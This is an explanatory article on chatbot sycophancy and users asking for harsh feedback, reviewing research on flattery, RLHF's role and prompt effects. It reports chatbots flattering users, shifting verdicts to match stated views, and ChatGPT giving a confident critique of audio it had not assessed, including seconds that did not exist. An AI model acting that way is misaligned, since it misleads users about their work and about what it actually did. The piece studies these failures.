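# Blunt feedback from chatbots: why people want it, and whether an assistant can be candid without hurting them

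## What does it mean for a chatbot to be honest about someone's work?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a program built on a large language model, which is trained on an enormous amount of human writing to produce text. People use chatbots to draft emails and fix code, and many also ask them whether their own stories, songs or business plans are any good. Chatbots have a reputation for saying yes. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and some users try to avoid it by asking for harsh criticism.

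Suppose someone pastes the first chapter of a novel into a chatbot and asks for "brutal honesty". The chapter's clear strength is a lively, believable conversation between two sisters, and its clear weakness is the four slow pages of family history that come first. A competent editor would mention both. Any reply contains a verdict, which is the judgement of the chapter's quality, and a tone, which is the wording of that judgement, anywhere from warm to hostile. The two can vary separately, as in these four invented lines of feedback on the chapter.

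| | Warm tone | Cold tone |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict right** | "The sisters are a pleasure to listen to. I'd bring them in on page one, because the family history will lose people before they meet them." | "Four pages of family history and nothing happens. Cut them. The dialogue is the only reason to keep reading." |
| **Verdict wrong** | "What an opening! The family history pulls the reader straight in. Don't change a word." | "The dialogue is wooden, like everything else here. You have no ear for speech. Find another hobby." |

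"Find another hobby" is just as inaccurate as "Don't change a word", because it denies the book's strength while the flattery hides its weakness. A writer who believed either reply would make the book worse. A person who asks for brutal honesty probably pictures a choice between "Don't change a word" and "Cut them". They may mistake the cruel reply for honesty more easily than the flattering one because it is so unpleasant to read.

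Researchers at MIT make a similar distinction, which LaMontagne describes in *AI Sycophancy*. In "numerical" sycophancy the answer itself moves towards the user's beliefs, while "verbal" sycophancy covers flattery, reassurance and tone. The match is loose, because flattery about a chapter is already a verdict on it. Experimenters also separate the two. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gave an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot identical instructions on tone and varied only how each responded to people's views. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave an "objective" chatbot instructions that roughly match the top left cell of the table. It was to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason, while staying respectful and avoiding needless harshness.

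### The terms, and a hard case for each

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or defer to the user more than the facts or the work warrant. In the dictionary definitions collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), a sycophant flatters the powerful to gain something. That motive is hard to apply to AI systems, which, as *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) points out, lack the intentions and social position of a human flatterer. The definition used here therefore leaves motive aside and compares the reply with what the work deserves.

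Deserved praise is the hard case. Telling the novelist that the dialogue is lively is not sycophantic, because it's true. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by defining sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Rehani and colleagues instead use a scale on which a chatbot scores as more sycophantic when readers see it support the user's viewpoint and less so when they see it disagree, regardless of who is right. That is practical for topics with no agreed answer, but if the scale were applied to a chapter, accurate praise would raise the chatbot's sycophancy score.

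How much praise does a piece of work deserve? Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, offer a formula:

excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

On one view, the more someone's work exceeds what one would expect from them, the more praise it warrants. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum has earned an excited "great job", but an engineer who solves it has not. Similarly, a schoolchild would deserve more praise than a published novelist for the same chapter. That seems right for praise of effort or progress, but the verdict on the chapter itself, such as that four of its pages are slow, should be the same for both.

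People also disagree about when praise becomes excessive. When Vennemeyer and colleagues asked two very experienced American schoolteachers to mark excessive praise, the teachers' agreement was 0.58 on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Excessive praise was far more common in subjects without an answer key. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry. A novel is closer to moral reasoning than to chemistry, since it has no answer key either.

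A chatbot can misjudge someone's work without being sycophantic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) restricts its analysis to questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that it doesn't count ignorance as sycophancy. The novelist could run a similar check by submitting the pages once as their own and once as someone else's. A chatbot that praises the family history both times is a poor judge of openings, whereas praising it only when the novelist claims it is sycophancy.

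*Candour* means stating the verdict that the assistant's assessment supports, including the unwelcome parts, in any tone. A candid chatbot can still be wrong, so useful honesty about someone's work also takes competence. Candour is harder to judge when the assistant notices a flaw nobody asked about, as when the novelist wants only the commas checked. *Alignment Without Understanding* observes that flattery often works by leaving faults out, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues list the omission of relevant concerns among the forms of sycophancy. But the novelist doesn't want a lecture on structure either. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how its Claude model should behave, bases the answer on the user's final goals. Under it, an assistant fixing one bug should point out others it notices, but a request to improve an essay's flow does not license rewriting its content. By that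 reasoning, one sentence about the slow opening is enough before the assistant turns to the commas. If the novelist asks whether the chapter is ready for an agent, however, leaving out the slow opening is plainly a failure of candour.

*Harshness* is a severe or hostile tone, and it may accompany a right or a wrong verdict. "Cut them" is borderline because nothing softens it, but it is about the pages, and many working writers would take it as routine. "You have no ear for speech" is harsher because it is about the person. Bad news alone doesn't make a reply harsh, since a chatbot can say very gently that a chapter is nowhere near ready.

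*Warmth* is wording that signals friendliness, empathy and good intent towards the user, but enthusiasm can be ambiguous. Rehani and colleagues found that excitement is one of three strands of perceived sycophancy, along with uncritical agreement and obsequiousness, and that it was associated with favourable impressions of the chatbot. "I'd love to read the next chapter" can be mere friendliness, but a hopeful writer may well take it as a judgement that the chapter is good. If the assistant thinks the chapter fails, the line is misleading.

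*Validation* means telling users that their feelings, views, actions or work are right or good, whether or not they are. Imagine someone whose father has just died and who shares a poem for the funeral. "Of course you miss him" validates a feeling without judging the poem. Vennemeyer and colleagues separate such remarks from praise for that reason, although an earlier framework by Cheng and colleagues, summarised by Rehani and colleagues, treats affirming feelings as a sign of social sycophancy. Calling the poem a masterpiece does judge it, and is false if the poem is ordinary. Some people would tell that lie. *The Claude Constitution’s Ethical Framework*, a commentary on Anthropic's document, holds that white lies are wrong and that one sometimes has to tell them anyway. Here the assistant seldom needs to, since a funeral poem can serve its purpose without being assessed as literature and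 the mourner may not be asking for an assessment.

### How training can reward agreement

Part of the explanation for sycophancy lies in preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers that people score more highly. It goes roughly like this:

1. Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text, and usually train it further on example conversations so that it behaves like an assistant.
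2. They collect comparisons. A rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one.
3. They train a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices. It gives each reply a score, and the gap between two scores sets the predicted odds. In the most common version, the chance that raters prefer reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%.
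4. They adjust the chatbot to produce replies that the preference model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

Flattery can enter this procedure without anyone asking for it, if raters comparing replies pick the agreeing one slightly more often than they should. The last step can then amplify this bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual technical name for the procedure.) In the idealised case, training multiplies the old probability of each reply by e^(β × score), where β is how hard the developers push for higher-scoring replies, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

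Suppose, as a made-up example, that raters choose the flattering one of two otherwise equal replies 56 times in 100, and the untrained chatbot flatters 30% of the time. With the raters' preference unchanged, flattery rises to 35% when β is 1, 59% when β is 5, and 83% when β is 10. Shapira and colleagues also show that training does not increase flattery if agreeing replies are no more common among high-scoring replies than elsewhere, and that the effect nearly vanishes if the user's view barely changes how the original model answers.

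*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study from Anthropic, tested whether five assistants of that time changed their feedback to suit the user. It asked each assistant for comments on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems, then asked again with a sentence added, such as one saying that the user wrote the text or really disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether the new comments were more positive than the original ones. They frequently were when the user claimed to have written or liked the text, and they were frequently more negative when the user disliked it, although the text was the same. The test cannot show which comments were correct, only that they changed with what the user said. Deference can therefore produce cold feedback too, and a writer who says their chapter is rubbish may get agreement for that reason alone.

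To find out why, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies that people had already compared, using 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people had chosen. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen.

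Another test used 266 common misconceptions. The preference model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually beat the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher in 45% of cases. Human raters also favoured the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, so vanity is a poor explanation for their mistakes. Some of what looks like a preference for flattery is probably a failure to notice well-written errors.

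Training Claude 2 against Anthropic's preference model had mixed effects. Biased feedback increased during this stage, but the model was already sycophantic before it began, so earlier training must have contributed. These models all date from 2023, and later sections assess their successors.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, have since re-examined the explanation using three sets of human comparisons, including the one Sharma and colleagues used. In that set, the preferred reply was more validating than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less validating in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in public votes on the Chatbot Arena website and 1.5 points in a set from annotators in five countries. In all three sets, the two replies were most often equally validating, and much of the preference for validation appeared where the user was right. But when Chatbot Arena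 users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points.

The 2023 explanation therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. Raters don't seem to prefer flattery in every case, but Shapira and colleagues' calculations imply that even a small preference for it can matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that comparisons in which many users happen to be right may teach a model to agree with users in general. Replacing the human raters with a model doesn't remove the problem. When Bhattacharjee's team trained a small model using an automated judge, scoring rules that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rules that played those values down.

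### What users and designers object to

Many users find a chatbot's flattery patronising. *AI Sycophancy* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied posts and comments from the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user complained that every technical answer began with compliments. Another, who was building a startup, deliberately gave the chatbot weak ideas, and it supported all of them. Such users asked for a judgement and feel that the chatbot managed their mood instead. The companies' stated rules support their complaint. OpenAI's specification already prohibited sycophancy when the April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, as *SpecEval* (2025) notes.

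Designers have to write one set of defaults for millions of people whose circumstances they cannot see. Anthropic wants Claude to speak frankly and treat users as intelligent adults, and counts both flattery and moralising as failures of care. It also wants Claude to weigh users' long-term wellbeing, warns that some may be minors despite the age rule, and admits that how much latitude to give people is a difficult question. This caution has some basis in the Reddit material, where Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation sought out the affirmation that others complained about and valued it as support. Other users warned that these people were the most likely to become dependent on it.

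Separating verdict from tone resolves much of this dispute. The startup founder objects to false verdicts, and much of what the designers fear is hostile wording, so a reply like the one in the top left cell of the table would address most of both concerns. But the news that a chapter isn't ready can hurt in any wording, and a request for brutal honesty may come in the same words from a novelist on her sixth book and from someone who hasn't slept for three days and has pinned all their hopes on their manuscript.

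## Why do people ask a chatbot for harsh criticism?

A novelist on her sixth book and someone who hasn't slept for three days may have different reasons for asking a chatbot to "be brutal". Research offers evidence for at least five motives, but only the evidence for one, distrust of chatbots' praise, comes from a study of chatbot users. The rest comes from research on how people deal with friends, teachers, sales agents and evaluators. It can show that people have these motives, but not how often the motives lead them to ask a chatbot for harsh criticism.

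### Friends soften the truth

A writer who shows a chapter to friends has reason to doubt what they say about it. In a study by Lupoli and colleagues (2017), people read a badly written essay and gave its writer feedback. Compassion for the writer made them more likely to tell well-meant lies, so the friends who care most about a writer may give the least reliable feedback. The writer may also struggle to tell which friends are frank, since *Harnessing the benefits of honesty* (Le and Chopik, 2025) cites research in which friends agreed little about who was honest.

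Friends underestimate how much a person wants feedback. *Just Letting You Know* (Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues, 2022) began with a pilot study on a university campus, where a researcher with lipstick, chocolate or red marker on her face handed out surveys. Of the 155 people who said they had noticed the mark, four told her. The others mostly explained that they hadn't wanted to seem rude or embarrass her, and only 3% of the explanations mentioned that speaking up might help.

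Five experiments then compared how much people wanted to hear about a problem and how much others thought they wanted to. Ratings ran from 0 to 10, except in the speech contest, where they ran from 1 to 10.

| Situation | People compared | Others' guess | Actual wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined problems at work | 721 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Remembered mistakes | 398 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Real feedback between friends, roommates or partners | 100 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
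| Remembered mistakes that nobody pointed out | 273 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Speech contest with a $50 prize | 204 | 5.2 | 7.3 |

The friends, roommates and partners talked about problems such as unwashed dishes, reckless driving and too much time on the phone. Given the choice, 86% of the receivers would have taken the feedback, but only 48% of the givers would have offered it. In the imagined work situations, people misjudged close friends about as badly as strangers. The gap was wider for serious problems, such as rude emails or errors in a report (2.2 points), than for minor ones, such as a sweat-stained shirt (0.8 points). Asking people to picture themselves making the mistake raised their guess from 4.2 to 5.8, still two points too low.

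People hold back criticism partly because they fear the other person's reaction, and that fear is often exaggerated. In *You can handle the truth*, Levine and Cohen (2018) randomly assigned people to be completely honest, to be kind, or to pay attention to how they communicated, in every conversation for three days. Others only imagined doing so. Honesty was more pleasant, brought people closer and did less harm to relationships than people expected. Levine and Cohen also had people give negative feedback to someone close to them, and conclude that speakers overestimate how badly others will take the truth.

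None of this shows that people want harshness. Abi-Esber and colleagues studied constructive feedback, meaning specific advice about something a person can change, given with their wellbeing in mind. Wiping off lipstick is also much quicker than repairing a weak novel, which may take a year. In the speech contest, speakers who received more concrete suggestions improved more between the practice and the final speech, with a correlation of 0.23. The correlation for remarks on what had gone badly was 0.16, which could be chance with 88 speakers. The two figures are too close to show that either kind of remark works better.

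A writer with this motive may ask for "brutal" criticism without wanting it to be that harsh. If every reader so far has softened the verdict, exaggerating the request is a sensible way to get a plain answer.

### Experienced people want to know what is wrong

The novelist with five books behind her may also want harsh criticism because she is experienced. In *Tell Me What I Did Wrong*, Finkelstein and Fishbach (2012) found that novices sought and responded to positive feedback, while experts sought and responded to negative feedback. The pattern held for learning a language, supporting environmental causes and using consumer products.

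A study described in the Learning Scientists' guest post *Two Myths about Feedback* (2016) asked American students of French to choose between an instructor who would emphasise what they were doing right and one who would focus on their mistakes and how to correct them. Beginners overwhelmingly preferred the first, and advanced students preferred the second.

Finkelstein and Fishbach argue that people use feedback for different purposes at different stages. A beginner in French is still deciding whether to commit to it, and praise encourages them to. An advanced student has already committed and wants to know how much progress they are making, so they take criticism as a sign that they have made too little and need to work harder. On this account, the same comment about four slow pages could make a first-time writer wonder whether to keep writing, while the experienced novelist would wonder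 which pages to cut.

The comparison doesn't show that anyone's preference changed with experience, because the beginners and the advanced students were different people. Students who hated correction may have dropped French before they reached the advanced class. The critical instructor they could choose also explained how to fix each mistake, which is much kinder than brutal criticism. A request for harshness is also weak evidence of expertise, because a beginner can ask for it simply because they believe serious writers do.

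### Bad news may be easier to take from a machine

When someone in a writing group criticizes a chapter, the writer learns that it is weak, and also that somebody they will meet again thinks so. The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word "face" for the standing that people try to protect in such encounters. Writers may ask a chatbot for harsh criticism because their standing in the group isn't at risk.

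Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023), in *Bad News? Send an AI. Good News? Send a Human*, compared how customers responded to offers from a human agent and from an AI. When an offer was worse than expected, customers were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from the AI. When it was better than expected, they responded better to the human. The study's explanation was that customers saw weaker intentions behind the AI's offers, so they thought it less greedy when the price was bad and less kind when the price was good.

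If feedback on writing works the same way, both halves of the result favour asking a chatbot for criticism. The writer need not suspect envy or spite behind a bad verdict, and a good verdict gives less of the pleasure of having impressed someone. Applying the result to writing is a guess, though, because a poor verdict on a chapter reflects on the person who wrote it, whereas a poor price reflects on the offer. Garvey and colleagues also found that making an AI seem more human led customers to see stronger intentions in it. Today's chatbots converse fluently and can sound friendly, which may reduce the advantage, and some users may prefer a cold, mechanical style partly because it makes the chatbot seem less human.

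Chatbot users sometimes mention the lack of an audience. Some of the Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied valued ChatGPT as a place to explore ideas without being judged. But they were defending its agreeable manner, so their comments are stronger evidence that people like the privacy than that they want criticism.

### Chatbots' praise has lost its value

The most direct evidence comes from the same Reddit study. On 1 January 2026, Noshin and colleagues searched the forum r/ChatGPT for 73 words and phrases related to sycophancy, taken from research papers. They kept 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from the previous six months, by 54,014 users. They read some of these posts and comments closely to identify themes, then used word lists to estimate how common each theme was in the whole collection.

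By that count, about 8% of the discussion concerned instructions for reducing sycophancy and 1.3% concerned loss of trust. Even in this collection, positive feelings about sycophantic behaviour were about as common as negative ones, at 10% and roughly 9.5%. These figures don't measure what share of ChatGPT users distrust its praise, because the search selected posts about flattery, word lists miscount, and Reddit's users are younger, more Western and more technically minded than the general public. The study is much better evidence of what the distrustful users think and do.

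People who ask for harsh criticism mainly complain that praise carries no information when a chatbot praises everything. Suppose a chatbot praises 95 of every 100 strong chapters and 90 of every 100 weak ones, and a writer thinks their own chapter is equally likely to be either. After hearing praise, the writer should raise their estimate of the chance that it is strong from 50% to only 51%.

Many users reached this conclusion by experiment. One described a quarrel to ChatGPT while playing an abusive character, and ChatGPT at first said that the character had lashed out. When the user claimed to be that character and to have been calm throughout, it praised their composure. Another gave the same proposal to a rival chatbot, which rejected the idea that ChatGPT had endorsed. A third noticed that ChatGPT gave way whenever they objected, although they knew that they were sometimes wrong. (Noshin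 and colleagues paraphrased users' words to protect their privacy, so the exact phrasing is not the users' own.)

One user had believed in a project because of ChatGPT's encouragement, then decided that the encouragement was flattery and lost all motivation to continue. The user still could not tell from this whether the project was any good.

Users' remedies include the following:

- They give ChatGPT a role, such as a rigorous instructor or a critical colleague, and save it in the chatbot's memory.
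- They write commands. One user found that starting an instruction with "Be" instead of "You are" made ChatGPT sound like Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant.
- They tell it what to do in place of flattery. One suggested listing the only phrases with which an answer may begin, because forbidding a habit seemed to draw attention to it.
- They hide the answer they hope for. Someone worried about an allergy to bananas might ask for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas without mentioning feeling ill.
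- They ask for faults directly, with questions such as "What am I overlooking?"

Some of these tactics mainly change the tone. A chatbot that sounds like Alexa can still approve of a bad business plan. Hiding the preferred answer and asking for faults are meant to change the verdict, which the users quoted in the study mostly care about. When instructions fail, some users skip the first paragraph of every reply, some move to another chatbot, and others stop discussing personal matters with AI.

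### Some people want a low opinion confirmed

Besides wanting an accurate or useful verdict, people may ask for harsh criticism because they want an unfavourable one. According to self-verification theory, which the social psychologist William Swann developed in the early 1980s, people want others to see them as they see themselves. A stable view of oneself makes other people's behaviour easier to predict, and evaluations that contradict it are unsettling. The theory predicts that people who think well of themselves will prefer favourable feedback, while those who think badly of themselves will prefer criticism, even though it may hurt.

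Giesler, Josephs and Swann (1996), in *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression*, let participants choose between favourable and unfavourable feedback about themselves. Among participants with clinical depression, 82% chose the unfavourable feedback, compared with 64% of non-depressed participants with low self-esteem and 25% of non-depressed participants with high self-esteem.

The differences are large, but the choice is a poor test for depression. Imagine 100 people, ten depressed and ninety with high self-esteem, who choose at these rates. About eight of the depressed people and 22 or 23 of the others would pick the unfavourable feedback, so nearly three in four of those who picked it would not be depressed.

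The feedback in this experiment was also about the person rather than their work. A writer can think a chapter is terrible, and want someone to confirm it, while still thinking well of themselves. The experiment took place decades before ChatGPT, so it could not test whether people with low self-esteem bring the same preference to a chatbot. If they do, a sycophantic chatbot may agree with them, and they could mistake its agreement for an independent opinion.

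### One request, several meanings

Someone with any of these motives might write "Be brutal", so any clues to the motive have to come from the rest of the message. The invented lines below show what the novelist, or someone else with the same chapter, might add.

| Motive | What might accompany "be brutal" |
|---|---|
| Friends soften the truth | "My sister and my book club loved it, which tells me nothing." |
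| Experience | "The dialogue is fine. Does the opening earn its length?" |
| Less embarrassment | "I'd be mortified if my writing group saw this draft." |
| Distrust of chatbot praise | "Skip the compliments. You called my last draft stunning and it wasn't." |
| Confirming a low opinion | "I already know I'm no good. I just need someone to say it." |

The first four lines are about the draft or its readers, and the last is about the writer. That is probably the most useful difference to look for, but it is an inference from the research, not a diagnosis. Plenty of confident people criticize themselves out of politeness, and a person in real distress may write one businesslike sentence.

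A user's response to accurate praise may reveal more about why they want harsh criticism. Suppose the chatbot points out that the sisters in a story interrupt each other in a way that makes them sound related. Because the praise is specific, a writer who is tired of flattery can check it against the page and may well accept it. Someone who wants a low opinion confirmed has a reason to dismiss it and keep asking until the verdict gets worse.

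The chatbot can also ask what the feedback is for. Answers such as "I'm sending it to an agent on Friday" or "I can't decide whether to cut the family history" help it choose what to criticise. If the writer says "I want to know if I should give up," they are asking about their life, and one chapter can't settle that. People can also have more than one motive, as when a beginner is sick of compliments and convinced that they have no talent.

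## Does asking for bluntness make a chatbot's judgement more accurate?

In April 2026 Jonas Čeika, who makes philosophy videos for YouTube, sent ChatGPT an audio file of fart sound effects and asked what it thought of "my music". According to Futurism, ChatGPT gave what it called an "honest reaction", saying the recording had a "late-night, slightly eerie vibe" and benefited from sounding more like atmosphere than a song.

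PC Gamer's *ChatGPT will praise the mood and 'bedroom/DIY texture' of fart sounds* (2026) describes how a journalist repeated the test by sending ChatGPT a YouTube link to the same 37 seconds of noise. ChatGPT promised "a real critique, not just hype". It praised the melody and congratulated the journalist on finishing songs, then criticised the structure, the mixing and the choice of sounds. It gave the idea 7 out of 10, the execution 5.5 to 6 and the potential 8. When the journalist accepted its offer of a second-by-second breakdown, it described 43 seconds of audio beyond the end of the recording.

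Flattery may explain why ChatGPT praised the noises, but not why it commented, at least once unfavourably, on audio that didn't exist. ChatGPT also failed to assess the material, and may never have processed it. Asking for bluntness might reduce the flattery, but it can't give ChatGPT the ability to assess audio. It may even hide the lack of that ability, because a list of faults looks like proof that someone has listened. Two exchanges can't show how often this happens. Neither report describes sending the recording as a stranger's work, which would have shown how much of the praise depended on the words "my music".

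Chatbots also praise meaningless text. Vennemeyer and colleagues had a simulated teacher show Claude Sonnet 4.6 the sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", and the model praised its "poetic, contemplative quality". Across all their tests, they found excessive praise in 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies, 15.1% of GPT-5.4's and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's.

### How far an instruction reduces flattery

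Developers often set a chatbot's style with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation. Naveed and Fain used system prompts to compare four styles of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model:

- The *default* style had no added instructions.
- The *objective* style, described earlier, was also to point out flaws even when nobody asked, admit uncertainty and skip unnecessary praise.
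- The *soft-sycophantic* style was to begin with agreement and raise any concern gently.
- The *hard-sycophantic* style was to agree even when in doubt, and never to call the user wrong.

They then repeated Sharma and colleagues' feedback test, which checks whether a model's comments change when the user adds a sentence about the work. The table shows how often GPT-4o, the judging model, rated the comments more positive with the added sentence than without it, excluding ties. A model whose comments were unaffected by the sentence would score about 50%.

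| Sentence added | Default | Objective | Soft-sycophantic | Hard-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 94.7% | 65.2% | 91.6% | 90.4% |
| "I wrote" | 79.5% | 64.4% | 81.1% | 80.8% |
| "I did not write" | 45.6% | 48.0% | 39.1% | 37.6% |
| "I really dislike" | 2.2% | 7.1% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

The objective instructions removed about two thirds of the model's bias towards work the user liked and about half of its bias towards work the user had written. They did very little to reduce its bias against work the user disliked. Although the prompt included an instruction not to adopt the user's conclusions, the model's comments still turned colder in about 93% of the decided cases when the user disliked the work. Even good instructions may therefore not stop a chatbot from agreeing with a self-critical writer. The default style was also about as biased as the two styles in which Naveed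 and Fain told the model to flatter.

Naveed and Fain's factual tests come closer to measuring accuracy than the feedback test, which can't show which comments were correct. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test in which no user states an opinion, the model answered 53.0% of questions correctly in the objective style and 54.3% in the default. On TruthfulQA, where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, it finished with 81.9% correct in the objective style, 59.6% in the default and 8.7% in the hard-sycophantic style. The instructions added no knowledge, but they helped the model keep the right answers it already had. They may also help it keep to an accurate verdict on a chapter, if it can reach one. However, in one of Naveed and Fain's two user studies, feedback in the objective style did not lead to detectably better emails.

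Telling a chatbot not to defer to the user can also make it less certain of correct answers. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) gave three models questions together with a user's mistaken belief. Adding an anti-sycophancy instruction often reduced the errors that echoed the belief, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But with step-by-step reasoning switched off, DeepSeek and Doubao also switched from correct answers to uncertain ones, at rates of 21.8% and 20.9%.

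### What praise and criticism tell a writer

Suppose that half of all drafts are good and that a writer knows nothing else about their own. If a critic praises it, the chance that it is good becomes

g / (g + w)

where g is the share of good drafts that the critic praises and w is the share of weak ones. The same reasoning gives the chance that a draft is weak after the critic condemns it. Here are three invented critics who either praise a draft or condemn it.

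| Critic | Praises good drafts | Praises weak drafts | Chance of "good" after praise | Chance of "weak" after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatterer | 95% | 85% | 53% | 75% |
| Harsh critic | 15% | 5% | 75% | 53% |
| Discerning critic | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

The flatterer's praise is nearly uninformative, like that of the chatbot in the earlier example. The harsh critic's condemnation is just as uninformative, because the critic condemns 85% of good drafts as well as 95% of weak ones. Each of them is right about 55% of drafts, so a writer who swaps the flatterer for the harsh critic gets no more accuracy, only mistakes about good drafts instead of weak ones. The verdicts they rarely give are more informative. When the flatterer criticises a draft, for example, it is weak three times in four.

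The discerning critic is the useful one because its verdict depends much more on the draft. But if one draft in ten is good, its praise raises the chance that a draft is good from 10% to only about 31%.

### Harsher reviewers mostly lower their scores

To find out which of these critics a harsh prompt produces, researchers need work that people have already judged, such as scientific papers, which human reviewers score before publication. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), AI reviewers scored the same papers under a standard prompt and a strict one. The strict prompt lowered the average overall score from 6.3 to 4.9, and 95% of papers scored lower. The papers stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean an identical order, and 0 no relation). The strict prompt also didn't make the AI reviewers consistently better at ignoring rewording that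 left a paper's content unchanged. GPT-5 mini became more favourable to the reworded papers, while a Qwen model became less so.

*Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) compared human reviewers' scores for the soundness of papers with DeepSeek-V3.2's scores under six prompts. The model's scores were on average 0.56 points above the reviewers' under the most generous prompt and about 0.18 above under the two least generous. Its typical error fell from 0.59 to about 0.40 because the less generous prompts reduced this inflation. But the model got hardly any better at telling which papers were sounder, since the rank correlation with the human scores stayed between 0.30 and 0.33 across all six prompts. One of the two least generous prompts was labelled "constructive", so reducing inflated scores may not require a hostile instruction.

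A stricter prompt might therefore lower the novelist's score from an inflated 8 out of 10 to a more realistic 6, but it probably wouldn't help her learn which of two openings is better.

Some chatbots already score work about as severely as people do. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that Gemini rated papers more generously than human reviewers did. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models didn't differ significantly from human reviewers on papers that were rejected or accepted as posters, and they were harsher on papers the conference had chosen for talks. Making these models more severe could make them less accurate, especially about the best work.

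*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a user's wish for severe feedback can backfire. The researchers studied the notes that chatbots keep about users from one conversation to the next. In one set of conversations, the user described a setback caused by lax feedback, such as a failed exam, and was frustrated at having been reassured instead of corrected. Five Claude models could save a note about this, and 92% of the notes they wrote contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work. The researchers then loaded the notes into new conversations and asked for feedback on work that was sound.

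Without notes, the models claimed there were flaws in at most 4% of 40 sound arguments. With them, the rate was 46% for Opus 4.8, 54% for Fable 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7 and 64.5% for Sonnet 5. All five models also marked down fully correct maths proofs. When Opus 4.7 had to choose between the user's poem and a worse one, the notes cut its preference for the user's poem from 55% to 24%.

Notes from users who had asked for kindness had the opposite effect. Sonnet 5 preferred the user's weaker poem in 84% of pairs, up from 52.5%, and Sonnet 4.6 missed 29.3% of errors in maths solutions, up from 22.0%.

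The formula above shows how much this costs the user. Without notes, Fable 5 missed 18.7% of fallacious arguments. If half of a user's arguments are fallacious, an objection from Fable 5 raises the chance of a real flaw from 50% to about 95%. With the notes, even if it caught every fallacy, an objection would raise the chance only to 65%. (The estimate is rough, because the fallacious and the sound arguments came from different collections.)

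The experiment used saved notes about a bad experience, which differ from a typed request to "be brutal". It also tested the notes on sound work, where harsher judgement can only make a model less accurate. The same notes might help models catch more real errors in flawed work. Even so, the results are a warning to the Reddit users who store a critical role in ChatGPT's memory. They may differ from the results of Naveed and Fain's objective prompt because the instructions were different. Naveed and Fain told the model to change its mind only for good reasons, whereas a note that a user hates reassurance gives the model a reason to find something wrong. This explanation is a guess, because neither study compared the two kinds of instruction on the same model and the same work.

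### Finding the fault that matters

A critic can be suitably harsh and still complain about the wrong thing. Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Help Me Write a Story*, using eight models that are now at least two years old. They took 326 very short stories and made three damaged copies of each. One copy was machine-translated into German and back ten times, one had two neighbouring sentences swapped, and one had a sentence missing. With the originals, that made about 1,300 stories. The prompts told each model to reply "The text is perfect as-is" if it found no problem.

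A model that used that phrase at random would have been right about 25% of the time. GPT-3.5 used it in 43% of its replies and was right 29% of the time when it did. GPT-4 used it in 25% of its replies and was right 40% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most reliable. It called few stories perfect, but nearly half of those were damaged.

People then rated a sample of the feedback on scales from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.83 for whether its suggestions would improve the story and 0.76 for whether they would fix the story's biggest problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.79 and 0.70. The models often gave reasonable advice about something minor but missed the biggest problem.

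One prompt challenged the models to spot the one problem in the text, which is fairly close to asking for blunt criticism. It scored 0.44 for finding the biggest problem. A prompt that asked for a bulleted list and named kinds of problem to look for scored 0.72, but a list has more chances to include the right answer. A prompt that asked for one sentence of feedback is a fairer comparison, and it still scored higher than the challenge, at 0.54. The models also gave worse suggestions on the undamaged stories than on the damaged ones, which is a reason to be wary of demanding faults in a decent draft.

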